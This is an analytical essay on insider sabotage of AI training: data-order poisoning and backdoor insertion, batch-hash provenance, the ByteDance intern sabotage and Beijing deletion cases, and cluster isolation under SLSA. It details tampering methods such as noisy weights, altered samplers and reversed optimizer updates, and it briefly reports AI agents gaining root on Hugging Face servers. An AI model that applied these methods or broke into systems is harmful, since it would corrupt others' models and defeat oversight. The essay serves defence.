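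Planting a chosen behaviour is much harder. The 2021 backdoor attack computed gradients for 300 candidate batches to imitate each poisoned one. Shumailov and colleagues point out that more data gives the attacker more batches to choose from. But a large language model needs a whole cluster to process one batch, so a person with a shell on a few nodes couldn't run this search at full scale, although a smaller substitute model might reduce the compute needed. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this attack in large-scale pretraining.

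Order matters more if the dataset already contains poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model with poisoned examples at the start, at the end or spread throughout the data, and spreading them worked best. Examples at the start were mostly ineffective because later clean training gradually removed the backdoor. At the end, 100 or more examples worked if the learning rate was constant but failed if it had fallen close to zero. In a separate test, they inserted poisoned batches at three points in the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model while holding the learning rate fixed. The model learned the backdoor after about four batches at each point. Position therefore seems to matter largely because it determines the learning rate and how much clean training follows.

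For an insider, skipping or repeating examples looks more practical than devising a harmful order. A modified sampler could skip the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or show the model a few chosen documents many times. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 didn't. They didn't test whether repeating 100 documents would have the same effect as using 250 different ones, but someone who controls the sampler could try it without adding a file.

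### Losing the ability to reproduce a run

Even a harmless change to the data order makes the run differ from its record. The finished model retains some evidence of the order. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to assign higher probability to examples they saw later in training. They used this to test more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the link between the model's probabilities and the original training order was so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million tests.

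Their test needs the actual sequence of examples, not just a list of the datasets. Researchers who want to repeat or study a run need that sequence too. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) had to leave out one of the PolyPythias seeds because the released data lacked the indices showing what that run had trained on, even though the project had set out to publish its runs for study. A lab that wants to check a stretch of training by replaying it also needs the exact batches.

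### What a dataset hash leaves out

A provenance record may identify the training data by a hash of its files. The hash depends only on the files' contents, not on how the job read them. If a dataset has four examples, A to D, the hash is the same for a run that reads them in order, a run that reads them in reverse, and a run that reads A twice and never reads D.

The effect can be large in a real run. Suppose a job is going through its data once and has used a fraction p of it when it restarts. Somebody has changed the seed, but the sampler skips ahead by the saved number of batches as usual. Each example was in the used part of the old order with probability p, and it falls in the remaining part of the new order with probability 1 − p. The fraction of examples that the model sees twice is therefore

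p(1 − p),

and the fraction that it never sees is the same. If the restart comes halfway through, the model sees a quarter of the dataset twice and misses another quarter entirely. The total number of samples is still correct, the files haven't changed, and the loss would probably look normal.

An assessor can work out the intended order from the seed, the dataset hash, the mixture weights, the sample length, the number of ranks and the exact version of the shuffling code. A seed recorded only at launch would not show the change in this example, so the platform would also have to record the seed and the sampler's state at every restart. It could then compare them with the last checkpoint to detect a new seed, a gap or a repeated stretch. Meta's system already saves the position at every step, which makes this comparison easier.

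These values still describe what the job should have read. To record what it did read, the job can hash each batch as it enters the training step and chain the hashes:

h_t = H(h_t−1, batch_t)

H is the hash function. Each result depends on all the batches before it, so swapping, repeating or dropping a batch changes every later value in the chain. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for 250,000 steps would take up only 8 MB. In a distributed job, each rank would hash its own share, and the platform would combine the results in a fixed order.

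Choosing where to compute the hashes is difficult. A storage server can record which files the nodes request, but the nodes fetch data in advance and may shuffle it afterwards. The training process has access to the exact batch in use, but anyone who can alter that process can make it report false hashes. Even a correct batch hash doesn't prove that every example influenced the model, because altered code could multiply some examples' losses by zero after hashing them.

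Shumailov and colleagues argued that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their sampling came from. Recording the seed isn't enough, because a person could try many seeds and keep the one that gives the most useful order. The small variation between random orders suggests that this would have little effect on average loss, but nobody has established how much it could change a particular behaviour. A platform can prevent this by drawing the seed itself after the tenant has submitted the code and data, and reusing it whenever the job restarts.

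## The ByteDance sabotage case

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu for interfering with colleagues' training jobs. The case has the most detailed public record of any in which an insider tampered with AI training. Tian admits that he interfered, but he and his former colleagues disagree about how long it went on, whose work it affected, and whether he only stopped jobs or also secretly corrupted them.

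The record consists of ByteDance's statements, press reports of a civil judgment, a statement that former colleagues signed in October 2026, and Tian's interviews. These sources vary in reliability. The most detailed technical claims come from the colleagues, and no published court decision has confirmed their account.

### ByteDance's statements and lawsuit

ByteDance publicly confirmed on 19 October 2024, when rumours about the case were already spreading in China, that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project in its commercialisation technology team. It called the rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses above ten million dollars greatly exaggerated, and said its commercial projects were unaffected. The larger figure still spread, and two days later it was in the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously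 interfered’*.

According to an internal notice of 5 November, Tian was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack the training of the team's research projects (quoted in 申妈的朋友圈, *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026). ByteDance ended his internship and informed his university and two industry anti-fraud alliances.

ByteDance then sued Tian, and the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November 2024, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Company insiders told 申妈的朋友圈 that ByteDance had at first left the matter to Tian's university, but went to court because he kept denying responsibility.

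Some early coverage misdescribed the target. Insurance Journal (2024) reported an alleged attack on infrastructure for training large language models, but the two projects the colleagues name generated images and video.

### The judgment

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to Bloomberg, which reviewed a copy of the ruling. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report on 8 October 2026. Press accounts don't date the ruling, but it must fall between the filing and that report. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on 16 October 2026, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026).

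It is unclear whether the wages come on top of the 500,000 yuan. Bloomberg's report lists them separately, but Tian says the award happens to equal his pay for three years plus some of ByteDance's legal costs. He calls the result fair and says the court rejected ByteDance's other demands, including the apology.

ByteDance had sued in tort, the law of wrongful harm, but the court based its award on the internship contract. A court can find that an intern broke his contract without deciding which files he altered. Because the judgment isn't public, the award shows that the court held Tian liable but can't settle the technical dispute.

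### What the former colleagues allege

Tian told his side at length on the podcast *elsewhere别处发生* on 12 October 2026. Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters on GitHub. Five people signed it, according to 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026). They include the first author of LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and two joint first authors of Goku, a video-generation project.

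凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that all three signatories it looked up had been ByteDance interns. They probably saw much of what they describe, but they aren't neutral, because they regard themselves as the victims and wrote partly to warn Tian's investors.

According to the statement, the interference lasted from March to the end of July 2024. The first project affected was LlamaGen, which used fewer than 100 GPUs and relied on flan-t5-xxl, a public language model that converted captions into numbers for the image model. The statement reproduces a code change from March, attributed to Tian, that mixed random noise into the language model's weights. The image model trained badly until LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy of those weights, but the team did not work out why this helped.

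In April ByteDance launched Goku and gave it a growing share of the company's GPUs over the following months. The colleagues say that Tian, who ran a separate image project on more than a thousand GPUs, then made Goku his main target. They allege that he made several kinds of changes, mostly to the PyTorch files that the training jobs used.

| Alleged change | Effect on training | Access needed |
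|---|---|---|
| Noise in the text model's weights | The image model couldn't learn to follow captions | Write access to a shared folder, or the job of supplying the file |
| Different random seeds in the data sampler | Ranks no longer divided the data correctly, and nobody could repeat a run | Root in the container, to replace an installed PyTorch file |
| Reversed optimizer updates | Weights moved towards a higher loss | The same |
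| Altered gradient clipping | Oversized gradients reached the optimizer | The same |
| Skipped synchronization between processes | The whole job hung | The same |
| Killed processes | The job stopped | The job's own account, or root on the node |
| Commands hidden in checkpoints or on the shared disk | Later jobs ran the intruder's code | Write access to files that the jobs loaded |

None of these changes required a debugger. Tian allegedly worked almost entirely by editing files that the jobs then loaded. If an administrator owned the installed PyTorch files, an ordinary user couldn't have made most of the PyTorch changes, and the statement describes scripts that used root privileges to replace those files. An earlier, unsigned report from December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, alleges that Tian made the changes inside Docker containers, where Git,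 the team's system for tracking code, didn't record them.

Adding noise to the text model required the least access. According to 虎嗅, LlamaGen depended on text features that Tian provided, so he wouldn't have had to touch the project's code or its machines. Retellings differ on whether the noise was added to the model's weights or to features already computed from them. The difference matters for defence because anyone can check downloaded weights against the publisher's hash, but checking computed features requires recomputing at least some of them.

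The checkpoint allegation is technically plausible for mid-2024, when PyTorch's loader didn't yet restrict by default what a checkpoint could run.

### How much damage the changes could do

The statement includes the altered sampler code, which makes it possible to calculate the effect. PyTorch's distributed sampler normally shuffles the examples with the same seed on every rank, so all ranks have the same list and each takes a different share of it. The altered version set the seed from a nanosecond clock reading, so each rank took its share from a differently shuffled list.

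With N ranks, an example has a 1/N chance of landing in any one rank's share. The chance that no rank picks it during one pass through the data is

(1 − 1/N)^N,

which is about 37 per cent for any large N. About 26 per cent of the examples would appear more than once. If the altered file was on only one machine in a hundred, the model would miss only about 1 per cent of the data.

The colleagues found the altered sampler on one machine, and the public accounts don't show how many others had it. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the longest retelling of the statement, claims that jobs trained on some examples dozens of times. The altered seed can't explain that within a single pass, since the chance of a given example appearing even ten times is about one in ten million. Z Finance cautions that its timeline is based on one side's account.

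Random repeats and gaps of this kind probably wouldn't ruin a model. They would do more harm to debugging, because engineers couldn't replay a failure on the same batches.

虎嗅 reports that the altered clipping function doubled the gradients while the logs showed ordinary values. The names of files the colleagues found suggest that the team used AdamW. With that optimizer, steady doubling alone would have done little. But the function also no longer limited the occasional huge gradient, which could have caused the sudden jumps in the loss that the colleagues describe. Reversing the optimizer's updates would have been far more destructive, because every affected step undoes learning.

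### What Tian admits and denies

Tian describes a much smaller incident. He says that a new intern, whom he calls A, took over GPUs that colleagues were using and then began stopping their programs, targeting the less assertive members of the group. The colleagues complained to the team leader, who did nothing. Tian says he then had GPT write a program to stop or freeze A's jobs and free the GPUs for the others.

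According to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, he says he did this about five times over roughly ten days, always by hand. He rejects the word "poisoning" and insists he never touched anyone else's experiments. He also denies that he was short of GPUs himself. He told Bloomberg it was a "vigilante act", and he has repeatedly said it was wrong.

| | ByteDance | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
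| Period | June and July 2024 | March to the end of July 2024 | About ten days |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Altered PyTorch files, weights and checkpoints, and killed processes | A program that stopped or froze jobs |
| Target | Research projects in his team | LlamaGen and Goku | One intern's jobs |
| Motive | Unhappy with how the team shared resources | His own project needed more GPUs | Anger at how the intern treated others |

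ByteDance's notice is hard to reconcile with Tian's version. It describes two months of interference and altered code, and ByteDance wrote it two years before the podcast, when the company had access to the files and login records. Most of the colleagues' main allegations also predate the current dispute over Tian's start-up, because they appeared in the unsigned report in December 2024. But that report may well have come from the same circle, so it adds little independent support.

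The evidence for the colleagues' longer timeline is weaker. ByteDance dates the interference from June, not March. The main evidence for the March episode is the code change reproduced in the statement, and outsiders can't inspect the internal repository it came from. Competition for GPUs doesn't explain the March episode well, because the colleagues say that LlamaGen was too small to compete for large amounts of computing power. The December 2024 report suggests that Tian wanted to eliminate rival lines of research, which would fit better but is only an interpretation.

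Stopping a job can free its GPUs for someone else, but a job that continues with reversed updates or hangs while waiting for a missing process still occupies them. If Tian's colleagues are right about those changes, his motive wasn't simply to redistribute resources.

His denials have also changed. Company insiders told 申妈的朋友圈 that during the original dispute he blamed another intern and complained to the police about slander. On the podcast he said he had never blamed anyone else and had gone to the police, after checking with ByteDance, to find out who was posting about him online. By mid-October 2026 he hadn't publicly answered the statement's technical claims, and ByteDance hadn't commented on them.

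Together, the sources make it likely that Tian did more than stop five jobs, but how much more is uncertain. ByteDance has an interest in presenting the sabotage as a small research incident, the colleagues in presenting it as a long campaign against an important project, and Tian in presenting it as a brief lapse.

### Why an intern had so much access

Tian had more responsibility than his title suggests. He had been in the group for three years and led his own project. 虎嗅's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) argues that permissions depended on the work a person did, not their job title. Someone who runs a job on a thousand GPUs has to log in to the machines and change the software on them. Patching PyTorch and compiling custom routines are normal parts of debugging distributed training.

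The colleagues said that group members could also read and write files in one another's directories, so they did not need separate copies of datasets that were several terabytes in size. According to 虎嗅, ByteDance's security team watched for outside intruders and data leaks but did not monitor for one colleague secretly sabotaging another's experiments.

Tian says that A had administrator rights and openly used them to stop other people's programs. If he is right, at least two interns could interfere with colleagues' jobs. The parties disagree about who abused this access, but in every version of events, members of a team could reach each other's work on the cluster.

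### Why the faults looked ordinary

At first Goku's training stopped every day or two. Later it couldn't run for even two or three hours, and the loss kept jumping. During the worst one or two months, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the job around the clock and met twice a day to hand over their findings. They assumed the problems were the usual failures of large-scale training.

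The early failure rate gave them no reason to think otherwise. At Solar Open's failure rate per machine, a job on 100 machines, roughly the size the retellings give for Goku, would stop about every 34 hours, which is close to the "every day or two" the colleagues remember.

The later rate of one failure every two or three hours was more than ten times this standard, and about the same as that of Meta's Llama 3 run on some 2,000 machines. But a new research project changes its code constantly, and frequent restarts were common at ByteDance, where one job on 1,000 GPUs restarted about every nine hours. A team working under these conditions would have struggled to say how many failures were too many.

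The symptoms also resembled hardware trouble. The same program would run normally on 99 machines and misbehave on one, and restarting that machine would fix it. Z Finance adds that suspect machines passed when engineers tested them individually. Faulty chips can behave this way too, since some make errors only under particular workloads. According to 凤凰网科技, even when training recovered after a repair, the team couldn't tell whether the repair had worked or the fault just hadn't come back yet.

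Engineers first checked the code they were changing themselves. The alleged edits were a layer below, in a framework that thousands of other teams use without trouble. The colleagues also allege that Tian disguised the edits so that altered files looked untouched and monitoring figures looked normal.

They also say he was in the debugging group chat and attended the daily meetings, where he could learn what the team planned to check next and adjust his code accordingly. The team had opened the investigation to everyone involved because nobody suspected a colleague. If this account is accurate, sharing every finding probably prolonged the search, although restricting the discussion would have slowed the diagnosis of genuine faults.

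The first good chance to find the cause came in the spring, when replacing the text model's weights fixed LlamaGen. The author still had a bad copy and a good copy of what should have been the same public file. Comparing their hashes would have shown that the bad copy had changed. Comparing the weights would have shown that the change was widespread, suggesting a deliberate edit rather than a damaged disk block.

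### How the team traced the changes

On the morning of 30 July 2024, a team member examining a troublesome machine noticed that part of PyTorch's data-loading code in its container didn't look like the official version. The machine's login records showed only two users, the owner and Tian. When the team leader asked him about it, Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The leader had no more direct evidence and didn't pursue the matter further that day.

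The next day another colleague found suspicious files in Tian's personal directory. Their names referred to killing processes, gradient clipping and the AdamW optimizer. The team spent the day comparing the code in the files with the failures of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian, and the company dismissed him in August. Tian says he explained himself and apologised at a large online meeting at the end of July.

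A login record shows that someone's account was logged in to the machine, but not what the person did there. It also would not have shown an edit made to shared storage from another machine.

The files in the directory connect the person to the method more directly. But if group members could write to each other's directories, as the colleagues say, someone else could in principle have put the files there. The reports don't mention Tian making this argument, and his admission that he interfered with jobs makes it less likely that someone else planted them. If a suspect denied everything, the open permissions that made the sabotage easy would also give the defence a reasonable objection. Investigators could answer it with file ownership records and the storage server's access logs, but only if the suspect had no root access to the systems that kept them.

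Matching code to past failures is even harder. A script that makes a job hang proves that its author could have caused a particular hang. To show that the script did cause it, investigators need to know which version was on which machine at that moment, and they can't recover this from containers that the platform has since destroyed. This difficulty would help explain why the parties can still dispute the duration and scale of the sabotage after two years.

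### The Beijing deletion case

Another Beijing case from the same summer led to a prison sentence for an engineer whom reports identify only by the surname Wang. On 26 June 2026 an appeal court upheld his sentence of five years and ten months for destroying a computer information system. *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026) is based on the account of the Dongcheng District procuratorate, which prosecuted him.

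Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas. In July and August 2024 his company told his department three times to move its data from an old cluster to a new one, and said that staff would then no longer be allowed to use the old one. Wang confirmed that he had received the message. But his login to the old cluster still worked, and he used it on the afternoon of 3 September.

He looked for his department's folder but couldn't find it. He then opened the AI games department's folder and tried to list its contents, but gave up when the system was slow to respond. He ran a command with the highest administrator privileges to delete everything in the folder without a confirmation prompt, then went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it.

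IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that the sabotage affected about 89 terabytes of data, including several models for generating and rendering 3D images and the data used to train them. The games department halted development and spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the data.

The files were missing and the command was still running from an identifiable computer, so this clearly wasn't a hardware fault, and the dispute was about intent. Wang said he had deleted the data by mistake because he thought the company had abandoned the old cluster and didn't know that another department still used it. The technical record didn't rule this out, particularly since he had given up on listing the folder's contents before deleting them.

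Prosecutors concluded from Wang's chat messages that he wanted to clear space for private work. He had agreed to use the company's data and computing power to train models for an outside acquaintance, and the two were discussing changes to a model on the morning of the deletion. In a case like this, a log of every command on a cluster would show what the user did, but not whether the clean-up was careless or deliberate.

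The prosecutors also had to show that the law covered AI models. They argued that a model counts as a computer information system because it combines hardware, software and data. The conviction makes this argument a useful precedent for other companies. It could also matter for quieter tampering, because when the consequences are serious, Article 286 of China's Criminal Law covers altering data and programs as well as deleting them.

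Those consequences are easier to prove after a deletion. In Wang's case, the company's auditors counted more than 160,000 yuan in wages and over 40,000 yuan in computing costs for the recovery, and the court ordered Wang to pay about 204,000 yuan. An auditor pricing the damage to Goku would have to separate the failures Tian caused from those that would have happened anyway, then value months of experiments whose results the team could no longer trust. The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan of the 8 million it claimed, but the reports don't explain how the court arrived at that figure.

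The award against Tian doesn't show that his conduct was less serious than Wang's. The Haidian court was deciding a company's claim for money, and its finding of a breach of contract was not a ruling on whether Tian had also committed an offence. Wang faced a criminal court because his employer reported him to the police, seven weeks after the deletion. Some commentators nevertheless treat the difference between the two outcomes as a measure of seriousness. 杨, for example, describes Tian's conduct as a breach of contract that fell short of a crime.

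## Why root access breaks isolation between tenants

Tian could stop a colleague's jobs and Wang could delete another department's models because their access reached beyond their own work. Shared clusters try to isolate tenants so that one user can't affect another's job. How well the isolation works depends on what each account can do and where the cluster keeps its files and keys.

### What each kind of access reaches

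The table describes a typical cluster where every job runs in its own container and several small jobs may share a node. The platform runs programs called agents on each node to start, monitor and stop jobs.

| Access | The user's own job | Others' jobs on the node | Jobs on other nodes | The platform's agents and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job's own user | Yes | Only through a shared account or folder | Only through a shared account or folder | No |
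| Root in the job's container | Yes, including installed software | Through shared folders, or if the container is privileged or has a flaw | Through any network folders attached to the container | Only if the container is privileged, has a flaw or contains the platform's files |
| Root on the node | Yes | Yes | Often, through shared storage or keys on the node | The node's agents and any keys they hold |
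| Write access to shared storage | Yes, when the job next reads the files | Yes, if they read those files | Yes, if they read those files | Only if the platform loads its own programs or settings from there |

Write access to shared storage lets an attacker reach the most jobs with the least privilege, because it requires neither a root account nor a login on the victim's machines.

How much a root user can reach from inside a container depends on what the platform attaches to it. If the platform attaches the team's whole network file system and the file server accepts user IDs without verifying them, a root user in an ordinary container can usually impersonate colleagues and change their files, even without seeing their processes. Attaching only the job's own folders prevents this.

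Root access on one node can also give an attacker access to other nodes. Many Slurm clusters confirm which user sent a request with a single secret key stored on every node. An attacker with root on any node can read the key and could then send requests in other users' names. Kubernetes normally gives each node's agent separate credentials that work only for that node's jobs, which limits the damage an attacker can do from one node. The attacker can still take the credentials of every container running on that node.

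Organisations also tend to grant root per account rather than per machine. A researcher with such an account has the same power over jobs on every node they can log in to. Slurm's login module limits this reach by rejecting users who have no job on a node, but a researcher with root could disable the module on any node they have already entered.

### The five guarantees

SLSA grades build platforms by level. At Build Level 3, currently the highest, the platform must protect each build from any outside influence that the build didn't request. The current specification, version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, breaks this requirement into five guarantees.

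Four of SLSA's requirements rule out the possibility of interference, so a platform fails if one build could interfere with another, even if none ever does. SLSA also applies the requirement between builds in the same tenant's project, so the builds of two researchers on one team must be isolated from each other just as those of two rival companies must be.

Under the guarantee about secrets, a build cannot access any of the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. Root on the node gives access to the files and memory of the agents there, including any secrets they hold. A platform can protect the signing key by signing on a separate machine or in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without releasing it. But the agent still needs credentials to communicate with the control plane, and those are secrets too. Root in an ordinary container defeats the guarantee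 only if the platform has left a secret where the container can access it. One precaution in SLSA's guidance for assessors is to keep the control plane's file systems out of build environments.

SLSA requires that builds running at the same time be unable to influence one another, for example by altering the memory of another build's process on the same machine. Someone with root on the node can do this with a debugger. A user without root can also do it if teammates launch their jobs from one shared account and the jobs share a process list.

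Because ranks share gradients, a large job is only as well isolated as its least protected node.

SLSA's guidance on assessing platforms excludes attacks on availability, and stopping a colleague's jobs, which Tian admits, is mainly such an attack. The altered samplers and optimizers that his former colleagues allege would be in scope, because they change what the job produces.

Each build must also start in a new environment, with nothing left from earlier builds that could influence it. Someone with root in a container usually can't break this guarantee, because the platform destroys the container when the job ends. Someone with root on the node can alter the node's software or its stored container images, and the change then affects the next job. Reinstalling the node from a trusted image removes most such changes, but not changes to the firmware, the software built into the hardware.

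This guarantee fits training poorly. Under SLSA, assessors ask how long a compromised build environment could stay active, and for a training job that can be more than a week. If each restart counts as a new build, ByteDance's archive of installed packages also carries files from a job's first run into all the later ones. The platform would have to create and check that archive itself to keep one run from influencing the next.

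SLSA requires a build's output to be identical whether or not it uses a cache. Anyone who can write to the cache directory can break this requirement, and if teammates share a directory, the ordinary user of every job can write to it. For example, a job that loaded a rearranged copy of Megatron's saved data order would violate the requirement. The platform could restore the guarantee by filling the caches itself and giving jobs read-only access, but jobs would then have to recompile or recalculate whatever the platform hadn't prepared.

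The guarantee about remote influence is the easiest to break. If a platform offers a service that lets people influence a build remotely, the provenance must capture every such interaction as an external parameter. Kubernetes' exec command and a scheduler's option to attach to a running job are both such services. A platform that offers either without recording what users do through it breaks the guarantee, even when those users have ordinary accounts.

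However, the rule covers only services that the platform opens, and SLSA sets no requirements for the build itself. A tenant whose launch script started its own remote-login server might comply with the wording, since the build would have requested the influence. That server would let the tenant change the model as much as the platform's shell would.

### How close container root is to node root

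Containers are a weaker barrier than the table may suggest, particularly on GPU nodes. Most GPU nodes use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to make their GPUs available inside containers. The toolkit must run with high privileges on the node while a container is starting, so a flaw in it can give the container's user control of the node.

NVIDIA disclosed such a flaw in its Container Toolkit in July 2025, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), which reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin, lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as the fix. Kubernetes clusters that install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator needed Operator version 25.3.1. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker who could already run low-privileged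 code could use the flaw to run any code on the host.

In EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), the security group of a European research-computing federation gave its sites one week to install the fix, apply a workaround or remove the software.

The toolkit had another serious flaw in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates its severity at 8.5 and lists versions through 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260* warns that an attacker could escape the container or compromise the host. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards, so administrators have to update.

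Both flaws could give container root the powers of node root, but only on machines where administrators had not installed a recent fix. An assessor who accepts containers as the boundary should therefore ask how quickly the cluster team updates this software, which SLSA's questions about isolation also cover.

AI agents have also gained root access by breaking into systems. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports that agents gained root on one server. It also quotes an outside expert, who describes how they went from a single compromised pod (a Kubernetes group of containers) to full administrative access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

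### Whether the researcher is still a tenant

The guarantees assume that tenants and admins are different people. SLSA describes three types of adversary for assessors to consider:

- Project contributors can start builds, change those builds' environments and run any code inside them.
- Project maintainers can also change the source code and configuration of the build under attack.
- Platform administrators can, in addition, run any code on the platform, read and modify network traffic, obtain the control plane's cryptographic secrets, and access build environments remotely, for instance by SSH.

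A researcher with root on the nodes can run any code on them, enter any build environment there, read and change the traffic that passes through them, and take any secrets the platform keeps on them. SLSA defines an admin as a privileged user whose administrative access to the platform could let them tamper with builds or the control plane. The researcher fits this definition even if the cluster team has never given them that title.

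Remote login alone doesn't make somebody an admin. Contributors may already run any code inside their own builds, so a researcher who logs in to their own container gains little power beyond what the launch script already gave them. Mainly, they can now decide later what to run, without changing the script that the platform recorded. The role argument is therefore strong for root on the node but weak for a shell that reaches only the user's own container.

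Running the control plane on separate machines that the researcher can't enter protects the scheduler and the signing service, but the control plane still relies on each node to run the job it was sent. A draft SLSA track on build environments uses the term "compute platform" for the layer beneath the build platform, which consists of the host's operating system or hypervisor and its hardware. A researcher with root on the node controls the operating system in that layer. Even if the control plane starts the right job with the right inputs, it can't guarantee that the node runs the job faithfully.

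### Giving each tenant whole nodes

Large training jobs usually take up whole nodes, so a researcher with root may not share a machine with any other tenant. In that case, the researcher can't alter the memory of another tenant's build on the same machine, which is the example of interference SLSA gives. The shared file system, the caches and any keys on the node are still just as exposed. The next tenant to use the node also depends on the platform to remove whatever the previous one left there.

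If the "tenant" is a whole team, twenty researchers with root on the team's nodes can all alter one another's jobs. SLSA's rule also applies between builds within one project. The ByteDance case happened inside a single group, so reserving nodes for that group wouldn't have separated Tian from his colleagues. To satisfy the rule, the platform would have to reserve each node for one job at a time, limit root to that job's nodes, and restore them before anyone else used them.

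The software that manages whole machines can have flaws too. NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller automates the life cycle of bare-metal machines, which run a tenant's software directly, without a virtual machine. In September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in it, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The worst, with a severity of 9.8, came from login credentials written into the program. Version 2.0 fixed all 14. A dedicated node can be secure only if the privileged software that manages it is secure, though these flaws don't make dedicated nodes a bad idea.

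### Putting each job in a virtual machine

A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs the VMs on a physical machine, the host, and isolates them from each other. A researcher with root inside a VM can install any software and debug any process there without having root on the host. This would probably be enough for much of the work people want root for.

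Some build platforms already isolate work in VMs. *This Shit is Hard*, the software company Chainguard's account of its own system, describes Kubernetes pods that contain separate small VMs for building and testing. The company uses Kubernetes for convenience and doesn't rely on the pod for isolation. An attacker who takes over the build VM is less likely to reach the pod's credentials or affect later builds.

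If the platform creates a VM for each job, destroys it afterwards and keeps its own keys outside it, it can largely restore the guarantees about secrets, overlapping builds and new environments. A distributed job would need a VM on every node it uses. VMs don't protect a shared folder or cache attached to several of them, and the platform still needs to record remote shells into them. They also help only if researchers lack root on the host.

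The barrier around a VM can also fail. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. In a security challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company, a researcher showed that code inside one of its live VMs could read the host's memory, about 32 bytes per network packet. On his own test machines, he also gained root on the host. Kernel developers have merged a fix, and nobody has reported a real attack. The researcher's firm used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine. As such tools spread, researchers and attackers may find these flaws more often.

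A breach at NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, shows that the risk exists outside laboratories. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to reach a container in late November 2026. NHN Cloud later found malicious code on some of its hypervisors. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026) adds that some customers' virtual servers on those hypervisors showed signs of communicating with outside systems.

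NHN Cloud hasn't explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. The attacker could have used stolen credentials, for example, without escaping from a container or a VM. The breach is still a reason not to assess the VM barrier alone, because an attacker who can take over the hypervisor some other way doesn't need to break out of a VM.

Even with these failures, VMs seem to be the best technical option. An attacker inside a VM has to exploit an unusual flaw to reach other tenants' jobs, which a researcher with root on the host can do by running a command. Organisations that want to give researchers root could reasonably start by granting it inside a separate VM for each job.

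### Trusting the staff

Many labs would say that they don't treat their researchers as untrusted tenants, because they vet their staff, can dismiss them, and want them to fix problems quickly. SLSA allows for this, since it counts the people who must be trusted as part of the build platform. But a lab that gives this answer has conceded the role argument, because it is relying on its researchers not to alter other jobs rather than on the platform to stop them.

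Build Level 3 provides no evidence for that claim, though it can be true. SLSA states that the level doesn't cover a compromise of the platform itself, for instance by a malicious insider, so verifiers have to decide separately whether to trust the platform. SLSA suggests asking how employees could use privileged access, such as terminal access, to influence a build, roughly how many have it, and which controls, such as two-person approval and audit logs, would detect or prevent abuse.

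On a cluster where every researcher has root, security depends on trusting at least the entire research staff. SLSA instead recommends trusting a few well-protected systems and checking everything they produce. Its guiding principles note that individuals make mistakes, lose their credentials, and sometimes act maliciously. Even an honest researcher with root is dangerous if somebody steals their password.

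Accidents alone are a good reason to limit root access. *Overly Permissive Permissions in Experimentation*, an entry in Pillar Security's list of AI risks, gives the example of a researcher who runs an experiment as root and accidentally wipes shared storage. Its recommendations include withholding root by default and reviewing permissions regularly. Wang claimed that he ran his command by mistake, and it would have done the same damage if he had.

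Trusting people with root access works better when the group is small and clearly needs it. A lab could let five cluster engineers use root on the nodes, require a second person to approve each session, and keep the logs on a machine that none of the five controls. The lab would then have five admins to account for, and its researchers could remain tenants.

### Where isolation survives

Isolation between tenants doesn't require banning shells. A user can have a shell in a running job, and even root inside its container, without endangering anyone else's work if the platform meets several conditions:

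- The container isn't privileged and has its own process list.
- Each job runs under its own account, or at least no two people share one.
- The container can write only to its own job's folders, and the file server enforces this limit itself.
- No credentials for the scheduler, the node's agent or the signing service are within the container's reach.
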